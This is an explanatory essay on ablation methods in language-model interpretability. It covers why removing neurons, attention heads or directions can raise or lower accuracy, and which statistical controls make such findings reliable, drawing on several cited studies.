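Researchers sometimes check a result by running the experiment twice, once with the neurons' activations set to zero and once with them set to their averages. Agreement between the two runs is stronger evidence when the averages are further from zero.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Its units are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. It uses BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". BLiMP has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena.

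For each grammatical phenomenon, the researchers split pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences into two halves. They used one half to find the 1% of units whose activation sizes best separated the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. They then removed these units and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in the other half of the pairs.

In five of the models, the damage from zeroing units correlated almost perfectly with the damage from replacing their activations with averages, at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Kryvosheieva and colleagues explain that the average activations in the five models were extremely close to zero, typically between 0.00001 and 0.0001 in size, so using them was practically the same as zeroing. GPT-2 XL's averages were often well away from zero, so that model gave a real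 test of whether the two methods agree, and they agreed only moderately.

The replacement value was also unusual. According to the paper's description, it was a single average for each phenomenon, taken over all the units in all the layers. Positive and negative activations largely cancel in such an average, so it can be close to zero even if many units' own averages are far from zero. Setting each unit to its own average would be a more informative test, and we can't predict its result from the high correlations.

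### Measuring one neuron at a time

A model has so many MLP neurons that removing one usually changes very little. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 250,880 of them, Mishra found that the median effect of a single neuron on the loss over reasoning tokens was 0.000024. A sham change the size of a rounding error altered the loss by about 0.0001, so the median effect was about a quarter of the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect.

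To see whether the measurements were repeatable, Mishra split the examples in half and ranked the neurons separately on each half. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean they were identical, and we would expect 0 by chance.

| Neurons removed together | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

Larger groups stayed above 0.8. Which single neurons looked harmful would have depended on which half of the examples a researcher happened to use.

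Mishra then took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of removing each whole group with the sum of the effects of removing its neurons one at a time. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases, so those groups were useful. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which would suggest that the neurons did slightly more harm than good. The group's effect therefore had the opposite sign to the sum in 90% of cases, and it was typically about a tenth of the sum's size.

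### How harmful-looking neurons can be useful together

For example, suppose three neurons each signal that the subject of a sentence is plural. One signal is enough for the model to choose the right verb, which lowers its loss by 0.5. Each neuron also interferes slightly with other predictions, which raises the loss by 0.1.

| Neurons removed | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| Any one | −0.1 |
| Any two | −0.2 |
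| All three | +0.2 |

Suppose three neurons all signal the plural. Removing any one of them lowers the loss, because the other two still signal it. A researcher who tested them individually would call all three harmful and expect deleting them together to lower the loss by 0.3. Instead, deleting all three raises the loss by 0.2, because nothing is left to signal the plural.

A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring the loss again after each deletion instead of adding up the original scores. With two of the neurons gone, removing the third would raise the loss by 0.4, so the researcher would know to keep it. In a real model, this works only if the effects are large enough to measure. When they aren't, it makes sense to start with a group that gives repeatable results, split it in two, and keep splitting while the results stay repeatable.

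Mishra attributes the mismatch between groups and members to effects that cancel, but a small bias in the measurements could also produce it. If the single-neuron results were random noise around zero, about half of the 50 sums should have been positive. None were, so something systematic must have lowered them. A bias of −0.00002 per measurement would be enough, because it would shift the sum of 100 measurements by −0.002 but the one measurement of the whole group by only −0.00002. Adding up 100 of the sham changes would show whether such a bias exists.

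### How large a group to test

The figure of 100 comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one kind of task, so it isn't a general minimum. The right group size also depends on which neurons it includes. Removing four critical neurons destroyed Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's performance, while Arora and colleagues could control a model's subject-verb agreement with about 100 neurons chosen for their effect on it.

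Averaging over all tokens can also hide a single neuron's effect. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, roughly in the top or bottom 3% of their values. Suppose that removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.05 on one token in a thousand and changes nothing elsewhere. The average rise is 0.00005, half the smallest change Mishra could detect, but the rise on the affected tokens is 500 times that limit. A better test of a suspected neuron therefore uses texts on which it fires strongly, and checks separately that removing it does no damage elsewhere.

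Testing several group sizes is better than testing one, because damage doesn't grow steadily with the number of components removed. In Mishra's experiments with attention heads, accuracy stayed close to its original level as more heads were removed, then fell sharply. In the 1.5B models, the fall was so steep that Mishra missed it with widely spaced pruning levels and had to remove heads one at a time to see it. Removing a group may therefore appear harmless even when removing a few more components would make accuracy fall sharply.

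### Redundancy and self-repair

If removing a neuron changes nothing, the neuron may be irrelevant, or other parts of the model may be making up for its absence. Other neurons may already have been doing the same job (redundancy), like the three that signal a plural, or the remaining components may change their outputs in response to the removal (self-repair). Oskin's measurements in *Through the Looking Glass* suggest that self-repair can be large, since it offset about half of the expected drop in the logit.

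A researcher can distinguish self-repair from redundancy by removing a neuron in two runs, first with all later components frozen at their original outputs and then with those components free to respond. If the right answer's logit falls by 2 in the first run and by 1 in the second, self-repair has made up half of the loss. If the model still gives the right answer in the first run, the remaining neurons were already sufficient to produce it.

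Redundancy and compensation by later layers both make harmful neurons harder to detect. If ten neurons push a model toward the same wrong answer, removing one may not change the answer. Later layers could also restore a harmful push after it is removed, because their compensation doesn't depend on whether the push was helpful or harmful.

Recalling facts seems to involve a lot of redundancy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off and found that they usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers could still interpret them individually.

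The researchers looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds the name through negative activations, and an automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John.

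In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once, so we can often tell which concept a suspected neuron is adding. This can make a claim of harm more specific, because we can predict where the harm should occur. The "John" neuron helps with a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it would do harm if it also fired on a question about who wrote the second. However, knowing which concept a neuron adds doesn't tell us whether removing the neuron will change the answer, and it usually won't if many neurons support the same fact.

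### Removing a direction

When several neurons write the same signal, a researcher can remove the signal itself. If y is the output of an MLP block and r is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the signal, the new output is

y′ = y − (y · r) × r

Removing the direction r from a block's output subtracts every neuron's contribution along r. If ten neurons each write 0.3 along r, for a total of 3, removing the direction leaves zero, while removing one neuron leaves 2.7, which may still be enough to affect later layers.

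In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) compared the two operations in a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters. A quarter of each MLP block consisted of units that compute combinations such as "A and B" or "A and not B". One of these units distinguished very common tokens, such as "the" and commas, from words that carry content. Removing it changed the loss by less than 0.001.

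Removing the corresponding direction from the first layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For a unit that responded to sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. The damage was also greater at the positions where each signal should matter, by factors of 1.6 and 4.2. Oskin concludes that removing units one at a time in a redundant network systematically understates their importance.

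The ratios probably exaggerate the contrast. A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions usually contains very little of a layer's output, so almost any direction that the layer uses heavily would do much more damage. A direction with the same amount of variation but no known meaning would be a stricter control. The model is also small and has an unusual design, but the basic point follows from the arithmetic and should apply to ordinary models too.

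The special units in Oskin's model were also redundant across layers. Removing them from one layer at a time raised the loss by a combined total of about 3.5, while removing them from all layers at once raised it by 5.16. Removing the same number of ordinary units at random from every layer raised it by 4.63, so the special units were far less important than the 5.16 increase alone would suggest.

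Removing a direction can show that a signal causes a fault, but it doesn't identify which neurons to prune. One option is to rank neurons by how much they write along the direction, a × (d · r), and delete the top ones together. Deleting them could still do damage, because each neuron also writes along other directions. Removing the direction could also do damage if the model uses it for something good as well.

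### Random groups

A random control shows how much of an effect comes from removing any neurons at all. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran one for three group sizes and two replacement values. The table shows the average drop in accuracy on BLiMP, in percentage points.

| Units removed | Replacement | Chosen units | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
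| 1% | Average | 7.88 | 5.82 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Comparison with random units shows that most of the damage in the experiment with averages came from the intervention, not from the choice of units. Without that comparison, the experiment would seem to confirm the one with zeros, because the chosen units produced similar drops in both (7.88 and 7.61). Removing 5% of the units did the most damage, but it is much weaker evidence about the chosen units than removing 0.5%, because removing a random 5% did nearly as much.

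The averages also hide large differences between models. Zeroing the chosen 1% lowered Gemma's score by 20.91 points but DeepSeek-LLM-7B's by only 0.76, which is less than the average drop from zeroing random units.

Comparing against one random group isn't enough. In a preliminary test, Mishra removed a single attention head from the 7B DeepSeek model, and its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 1.4%. When three randomly chosen heads from early layers were each removed instead, accuracy fell by 1.2 points for the first, rose by 1.8 for the second and fell by 45.4 for the third. With only the first two for comparison, the chosen head would have looked unique, but the third shows that at least one other head is also very important. For this reason, Mishra draws no conclusion from the test.

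If k out of n random groups do at least as well as the chosen group, the probability that a random group would do so well is about (k + 1)/(n + 1). With three random groups, this estimate can't go below 1 in 4. Reaching the conventional threshold of 1 in 20 takes at least 19 random groups.

The random groups should also resemble the chosen one. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, drew their random groups from outside the chosen set and matched its mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. For MLP neurons, we would also want to match the layer, because some layers are much more sensitive than others. Matching the size of the activations as well would show whether choosing neurons by harm score works better than choosing active ones. If the chosen group was the best found in a search over hundreds of options, the random groups should come from an equally long search.

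Another useful control runs the same selection method with meaningless labels. Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only grammatical sentences, labeled half of them "ungrammatical", and searched for units that separated the two labels. Searches on different halves of these sentences shared about 1% of their units, compared with 63 to 95% for the real labels, so the method wasn't simply picking the same unusually active units every time. Someone looking for harmful neurons could shuffle the correct answers in the adaptation set and rerun the entire search. If the model still improved on the test set, the improvement couldn't have come from information about which answers were correct.

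### Repeating the test on fresh data

A net gain in accuracy is the number of answers that pruning fixed minus the number it broke. Suppose one deletion fixes 40 answers on the test set and breaks 20, while another fixes 200 and breaks 180, so both gain 20. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a fix or a break, the standard deviation of the net change would be the square root of the number of changed answers, or about 8 in the first case and 19 in the second. A gain of 20 is therefore unlikely to be luck in the first case but could easily be luck in the second. The second deletion also breaks 180 answers that the model had right, so we should hesitate to describe it as removing a fault.

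Repeating the search on fresh data can also show whether it finds the same neurons again. Li and Subramani tested this for circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behavior. They studied components that support a task, but the same question applies to a search for harmful neurons.

They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The units selected in at least half of the examples formed the task's circuit. They then zeroed the circuit and tested the model on 200 other examples.

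The table gives results for two attribution methods. "Recurring" is the median share of an example's selected units that belonged to the task's circuit. "Extra damage" is how many more accuracy points a task lost when the researchers removed its own circuit than when they removed another task's.

| Units | Attribution method | Recurring | Extra damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated Gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
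| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | Integrated Gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Very few of the selected neurons recurred. In Llama-3.2-3B, 10% of the MLP neurons is about 23,000, and at the median rate only about 900 of those would belong to the task's circuit. A ranking based on ten examples could therefore include many neurons that mattered only for those examples. Running the search on a second adaptation set and comparing the two lists would reveal this, even if both searches improved test accuracy.

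The choice of attribution method also mattered. Of all the neurons that the two methods identified for the same task, only 16% appeared in both lists. Both sets of neurons were usually important to the task, so lists that differ are incomplete but not necessarily wrong.

Finding the same units repeatedly does not prove that they matter. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently their method picked the same units for a phenomenon and how much removing them harmed performance. Similarly, Li and Subramani found that removing the neuron circuit for one task, working out which of two named people receives something, left accuracy unchanged.

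### Checking other tasks

The "extra damage" column suggests that neurons are better targets for pruning than heads and MLP blocks. Removing a circuit of heads and MLP blocks damaged other tasks nearly as much as its own, because the circuits for different tasks shared most of their parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP blocks. Neuron circuits barely overlapped, except those for two closely related sets of science questions.

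Mishra's results are less encouraging about separating one ability from another, because the neurons that matter most for reasoning also seem to matter for producing text in general. To find neurons specific to reasoning, Mishra subtracted each neuron's importance on other text from its importance on reasoning. Removing the top 1% by this difference raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, while removing the top 1% by importance on reasoning alone raised it by 0.70. Removing random groups, even ones ten times as large, raised it by less than 0.1.

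These findings are compatible, because the neurons for addition can differ from those for science questions even if the neurons most important for a long chain of reasoning are also the ones a model needs to write coherent sentences. This is another reason to test a pruned model on long answers as well as multiple-choice questions.

The most informative check would repeat the search for several tasks and test every pruned model on all of them. If pruning the neurons chosen for BoolQ improves performance on BoolQ but doesn't change performance on film reviews, the harm is specific to BoolQ. If it improves performance on film reviews as much as pruning the neurons chosen for film reviews does, the search has probably found a general problem, such as a tendency to ignore the requested answer format. If it improves performance on BoolQ but worsens it on film reviews, the model uses those neurons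 for something else.

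## Why removing a trained part can raise accuracy, and what it costs

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss over a wide variety of text. A part that lowers the loss overall can still cause mistakes on one task, and it will look harmful in a test of that task alone. Ali and colleagues found their gains from pruning neurons in tests of this kind.

Much of the best evidence on why removing a trained part can raise accuracy concerns whole attention heads or MLP layers. Heads, layers and neurons all add their outputs to the same residual stream, and the loss depends only on the total, so an explanation for heads could also apply to neurons. The size of the effects doesn't transfer to neurons, because a model has hundreds of heads but hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a head can write vectors in many directions while a neuron only scales one fixed vector.

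### Removing up to three heads

In an early example, Michel, Levy and Neubig (*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, 2019) removed each of the 96 attention heads in one part of a machine translation model, one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it, by only 0.15 to 0.24 points on a BLEU score of 36.05. When the researchers removed many heads together, starting with the least important, they could take out about 20% without noticeable damage, but quality dropped sharply beyond that.

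Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for larger gains in three language models with about 3 billion parameters each. They zeroed each head in turn and measured accuracy on a discovery set, which serves the same purpose as an adaptation set. They then took the ten heads whose removal gave the highest accuracy and tried zeroing every pair and every group of three among them. SmolLM3 has 576 heads, so they compared 741 options for it, including the single heads. They chose the option with the highest accuracy, breaking ties by which one turned fewer right answers wrong, and only then ran it on the test set.

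The discovery sets had 2,000 examples for three of the tasks and 374 for MBPP, a set of short programming problems. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. The table shows the gains on the test sets in percentage points.

| Task | Test examples | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | 13.10 | 1.40 | 6.30 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 2.35 | 2.14 | 2.54 |
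| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.29 | 1.63 | 2.14 |
| MBPP | 500 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 5.20 |

Some of these gains could be luck. SmolLM3's gain on MBPP is eight problems out of 500, and if the removal changed 100 answers, a net change of eight in either direction would be unremarkable. But all twelve changes are gains, which would happen about once in 4,000 times if each were an independent coin toss. Searching with 2,000 examples is also much less likely to produce a lucky choice than searching with ten.

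SmolLM3's arithmetic score rose from 70.4% to 83.5%, but the experiment doesn't show what the heads were doing. They may have interfered with calculation, or they may have affected how the model wrote its answers. Nguyen and colleagues also say they haven't established whether a different discovery set would lead to the same heads.

### A compromise between two tasks

To show how successful training could produce such a head, Nguyen and colleagues built a small attention model with three heads and trained it on two tasks that conflict. Each signal in these tasks is +1 or −1 at random:

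- In task A, the model receives the signals U and V, and the right output is b × V. It should ignore U.
- In task B, the model receives U and W, and the right output is a × U + c × W. It should give U a weight of a.

The model can give U only one weight, w, for both tasks. The average squared error that this causes is w² on task A and (w − a)² on task B. If a = 2, the possibilities include:

| Weight on U | Error on A | Error on B | Average |
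|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Training settles on a weight of 1, which gives the lowest average error. If one head supplies all the weight and nothing else, removing it reduces the weight to 0. The error on A falls from 1 to 0, the error on B rises from 1 to 4, and the average doubles. Anyone who tested only task A would conclude that the head was harmful, although the model had reached the best compromise between the two tasks.

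The result depends on one head supplying all the weight on U. Suppose b = 3 and the three heads share both weights equally. Removing one head then lowers the weight on U from 1 to 2/3, but also the weight on V from 3 to 2. The error on A becomes (2/3)² + 1² ≈ 1.44, which is higher than before.

The researchers prove that gradient descent concentrates each signal in one head. In their model, the weight that a head gives to a signal is

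o × v × tanh(q × k)

where o, v, q and k are four trained numbers. If all four start close to zero, each grows at a rate that depends on the product of the other three, so growth is very slow at first and then accelerates. The head with the most favorable random start gets there first. Once it supplies the needed weight, almost no error remains to make the other heads grow.

Each of the three signals is carried by a random head, independently of the others. The head that carries U therefore has a 2/3 chance of not carrying V and the same chance of not carrying W, so the chance that it carries neither is 4/9. If that head also carries V, removing it removes the useful signal for task A. With b = 3, the error on A would rise from 1 to 9.

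The proof makes strong assumptions. The model receives the signals already separated, and its weight matrices are diagonal, so it can't mix them. The random starting weights are very small, and training uses all possible data at every step. The data also contain no noise, which is useful because it rules out correcting overfitting as the reason that removing the head helps.

The most questionable assumption is that the model must treat U the same way in both tasks. The input shows which task it is, since V is missing in task B and W is missing in task A. A more flexible model could use U only when W is present and make no errors. Language models can often identify the task from the prompt, so they may be able to avoid many such conflicts. Nguyen and colleagues present the theory as one possible mechanism and don't claim that it explains the gains in real models.

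If the theory is right, removing the heads that hurt one task should make some other task worse. But the published results give each model's accuracy only on the task used to choose its heads. Li and colleagues found this pattern in groups of neurons in an experiment with sentiment and commonsense questions, although they amplified some neurons as well as zeroing others.

### When the same prompt has two good continuations

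Even a very flexible model trained to predict text has to divide its probability among the different ways the same prompt can continue. "Madrid is located in" can continue with "Spain" or with "the", as in "the center of Spain", but a test of factual knowledge counts only "Spain" as correct.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) reports that simplifying part of Pythia-1B lowered the probability of "the" after this prompt from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. The simplified model gives the factual answer, but the original may still have predicted correctly how such sentences usually continue.

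*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) describes a method called layer-selective rank reduction. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple components, which can be ordered from strongest to weakest. The method keeps the strongest components of one matrix and discards the rest, often more than 90% of the total. When applied to an MLP's output matrix, for example, it changes the write vectors of many neurons at once rather than deleting any neurons.

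Sharma and colleagues raised GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual questions, from 13.3% to 24.1% by removing weak components from a single layer. The gains came mostly from later MLP layers and from facts that were rare in the training data. The model had often given a common word such as "the" or "of" to questions it got right only after the change. When the researchers kept only the weak components, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when asked for someone's mother tongue.

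Ordinary text prediction got slightly worse, with perplexity rising from 4.8 to 5.0. On the test itself, accuracy sometimes improved while loss got worse. When GPT-J had to infer a person's gender from a short biography, simplification raised its accuracy from 70.9% to 97.5% but also raised its loss from 3.86 to 4.20.

Chen and colleagues reproduced the conflict in a two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences in which a trigger token was followed half the time by a token the model could work out from the context, and half the time by a fixed generic token. The model learned the generic token early, mostly in its second MLP layer, and its attention later learned to find the contextual token. The trained model gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5. When the researchers removed the second MLP layer, the model gave the contextual token a probability of about 0.98.

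By that measure, the whole layer looks harmful. But the test counted only the contextual token as correct, whereas in the training data the generic token was right half the time. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the average loss on data like the training data is about 0.69. Without the layer, the generic token can have a probability of at most 0.02, so the loss is at least

½ × −ln(0.98) + ½ × −ln(0.02) ≈ 1.97

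Removing the layer makes the model almost perfect on the test and nearly triples its loss on the text it was trained to predict.

This is the most direct explanation for neurons, because an MLP layer consists of them. It fits best when a test requires a specific word and the model prefers a more common one. It explains less about BoolQ, where the prompt asks for "yes" or "no" and neither word is much more generic than the other.

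### Small gains before a collapse

Removing more heads doesn't keep adding to the benefit. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied how StarCoder2 models complete Java code. They trained a separate classifier to predict, from a model's attention patterns, whether its next token would be right. They calculated Shapley scores, which divide the credit for the classifier's prediction among the heads. A head has an extreme score when the classifier relies heavily on its pattern to predict whether the token is right. The score doesn't measure how much the head contributes to the model's choice of token.

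The researchers zeroed growing numbers of heads and tested each model on 1,000 tokens it had originally predicted correctly and 1,000 it had got wrong. Removing a few heads with extreme scores, positive or negative, usually helped. The largest net gain was 271 correct tokens out of 2,000, when the 15-billion-parameter model predicted the ends of lines.

Removing more of these heads made every right answer wrong and corrected none of the wrong ones. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this happened after 100 to 400 of its 720 heads were removed, depending on the task and the sign of the scores. Removing random heads, or heads with scores near zero, lowered accuracy more gradually.

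The net gain of 271 overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because half of the test questions were ones the model had answered wrongly. Suppose a removal fixes 300 of the 1,000 wrong answers and breaks 29 of the 1,000 right ones. At the same rates, in a model that is normally right 90% of the time, the removal would fix 3.0% of all answers and break 2.6%, a gain of only 0.4 points.

Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits in the model compete to produce an answer, though they say this needs more research. Removing a few heads may resolve this competition, while removing too many may destroy the last working circuit. Removing heads helped whether their scores were positive or negative, which shows that the classifier can find influential heads but not that it can separate useful heads from harmful ones.

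Removing a whole MLP layer can also raise accuracy. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) tested models on yes/no questions about conversations, including versions with small changes that could reverse the answer. They zeroed one MLP layer at a time in Phi-3.5-mini. Accuracy rose when they removed layer 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 or 31, and fell when they removed layer 2, 9 or 16.

The researchers call a layer harmful if removing it raises accuracy at all, and they measured the gains on the same questions they used to label the layers. Answer bias could also explain some of the results. On the handwritten questions, Phi-3.5-mini correctly answered 66% of those whose answer was "yes" and 86% of those whose answer was "no". On the automatically generated questions, it correctly answered 91% and 70%, respectively. A layer that pushes the model toward "yes" could therefore look useful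 on one set and harmful on the other.

### Neurons that two aims share

Developers often train chat models to be both helpful and harmless, and these aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. The training uses a reward model, a language model adapted to score responses. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained some reward models on examples of helpfulness, some on examples of harmlessness and some on both. They used six small base models and three random seeds, for 54 reward models in total.

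In each model, they zeroed the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its training aim. The effect is clear in two of their tests, one where the better response is to refuse and one where it is to answer a question that only sounds dangerous.

| Trained for | Neurons zeroed | Accuracy, should refuse | Accuracy, should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | None | 98.7% | 5.8% |
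| | Top 10% | 71.2% | 32.8% |
| Helpfulness | None | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| | Top 10% | 27.5% | 70.1% |

Zeroing the neurons made each model worse at what it had learned and better at the opposite. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote one aim and inhibit the other.

A simpler explanation for the gains is that zeroing the neurons made the models' choices more random. These tests ask the model to choose between two responses, so guessing scores 50%. All four scores moved toward 50%, as did nearly all the other scores on tests with two options. A model that almost always prefers refusals does far worse than chance when it should answer, so making its choices more random raises its accuracy there. The researchers also found that zeroing the neurons moved the models' reward scores closer to zero, which suggests weaker preferences in general.

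About half of the neurons selected for helpfulness were also among those selected for harmlessness, compared with 30% when the researchers chose neurons at random but kept the number in each layer the same. They then zeroed different groups in the models trained on both aims:

| Neurons zeroed | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
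| Selected for harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Selected for helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

To test whether the shared neurons affect helpfulness and harmlessness in the same way, the researchers used activation patching, copying the neurons' activations into the mixed model once from a helpful model and once from a harmless one. They scored each test +1 if both changes moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the average score was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.375 for random ones. On helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, too close to zero to show much of a conflict.

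The shared neurons therefore seem to have learned incompatible roles, at least on harmlessness tests, but removing them worsened results on both kinds of test. According to Nguyen and colleagues' theory, removing a head helps only when the conflicting signal is separate from the useful ones. These neurons seem to combine the two, so pruning them isn't a good way to resolve the conflict.

### Suppressing copied words

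Some parts of a model regularly lower the right answer's logit on one kind of prompt because they correct a common mistake on others. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies an attention head of this kind in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers tend to predict "love" because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the model more likely to predict "war". This behavior, called copy suppression, accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

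Earlier researchers had found that the same head favored wrong answers. They had used unfinished sentences, such as one in which John and Mary go shopping and Mary then hands something to a person the model has to name. The right answer is "John". Other heads copy "John" from earlier in the sentence, and this head lowers that word's logit, as it would for any copied word. This reduces the right answer's lead, but not enough to change GPT-2's top prediction.

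A stronger version of the head could make accuracy misleading. Suppose it lowers a copied word's logit by 2:

| Right answer | Copied word's logit without the head | With the head | Best other word | Effect of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copied word | 10 | 8 | 8.5 | Causes a mistake |
| The other word | 10 | 8 | 9 | Prevents a mistake |

If every right answer in a benchmark appears in the prompt, removing GPT-2's copy-suppressing head can only raise accuracy, so a search for harmful parts would select it. Measuring loss on ordinary text would show that the head is useful, because it lowers the model's overall loss. Accuracy could show this too, but only on a test that includes prompts where copying is wrong.

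Copy suppression also explains some self-repair. If a researcher removes the heads that copy "John", the suppressing heads have less to suppress, so the logit for "John" falls less than expected. In this task, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces these heads. The heads may correct simple copying by earlier layers, or they may make the model less overconfident. Individual neurons can have a similar role. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found that a group called entropy neurons suppresses copying from the prompt in a range of language models. This suppression is especially relevant when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

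### Neurons that lower confidence

Entropy neurons make a model less confident but rarely change its top answer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found them in the last layers of several models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 7B. The neurons' write vectors are long but point in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, so they add very little to any logit directly. But they make the residual stream larger, so the final normalization step shrinks all the differences between logits.

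A neuron's signed contribution would not capture this effect because it is calculated with the normalization held fixed. Multiplying the neuron's activation by the length of its write vector could rank it very high. A researcher who relied on both measures might conclude that the neuron is highly active but useless.

To see what such a neuron can do, suppose a model chooses between two tokens and its choice leads by 6 logits. An entropy neuron halves the lead to 3. The model is right 95% of the time with or without the neuron, but its loss is different:

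| | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the neuron | 0.049 | 3.05 | 0.20 |
| Without the neuron | 0.002 | 6.00 | 0.30 |

The neuron slightly raises the loss on questions the model answers correctly and greatly lowers it on questions the model gets wrong. Accuracy is 95% with or without the neuron, so accuracy gives no reason to keep it. If removing the neuron also corrected a few close answers, it would look harmful based on accuracy alone. Loss can also be misleading if the test is too easy. In this example, removing the neuron would lower the average loss if the model were right more than about 98.5% of the time.

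Stolfo and colleagues observed the same pattern in a GPT-2 neuron. It slightly raised the loss on correct predictions but prevented very large losses when the model gave a wrong token a high probability. The neuron was especially active on repeated text, where a model can give one next token a very high probability. When the researchers capped the neuron's activation at its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) fell by up to 70%.

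They also found neurons that adjust confidence by moving predictions toward or away from how often each token appears overall. One such neuron in Pythia-410M makes the model less confident by moving its predictions closer to those frequencies. Removing it lowers the loss on tokens that the model already predicts correctly, so a test using only those tokens would make the neuron look harmful.

The best measure for neurons like these is calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. Calibration matters when people use these probabilities to decide which answers to check. It also matters when a model samples its words at random, because an overconfident model chooses unlikely words too rarely.

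### Deciding whether the cost is acceptable

How much harm removing a part does depends on what people use the model for. If a company uses a model only to answer yes/no questions about documents, it may not matter that the model gets worse at continuing stories. A general assistant needs broader testing. Higher loss on ordinary text can show that the model has lost generic knowledge or copy suppression, and worse calibration can show that it has lost neurons that regulate confidence. Tests that require the opposite behavior, such as answering when the original test rewarded refusal, can show whether improving one behavior has made the other worse.

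When a part helps one task and hurts another, switching it off temporarily may be better than pruning it. Nguyen and colleagues zeroed at most three heads without changing any weights, so the same model could run with those heads off for arithmetic and on for everything else. This requires a reliable way to recognize the task, but it avoids the damage permanent pruning would do to performance on all the other tasks.
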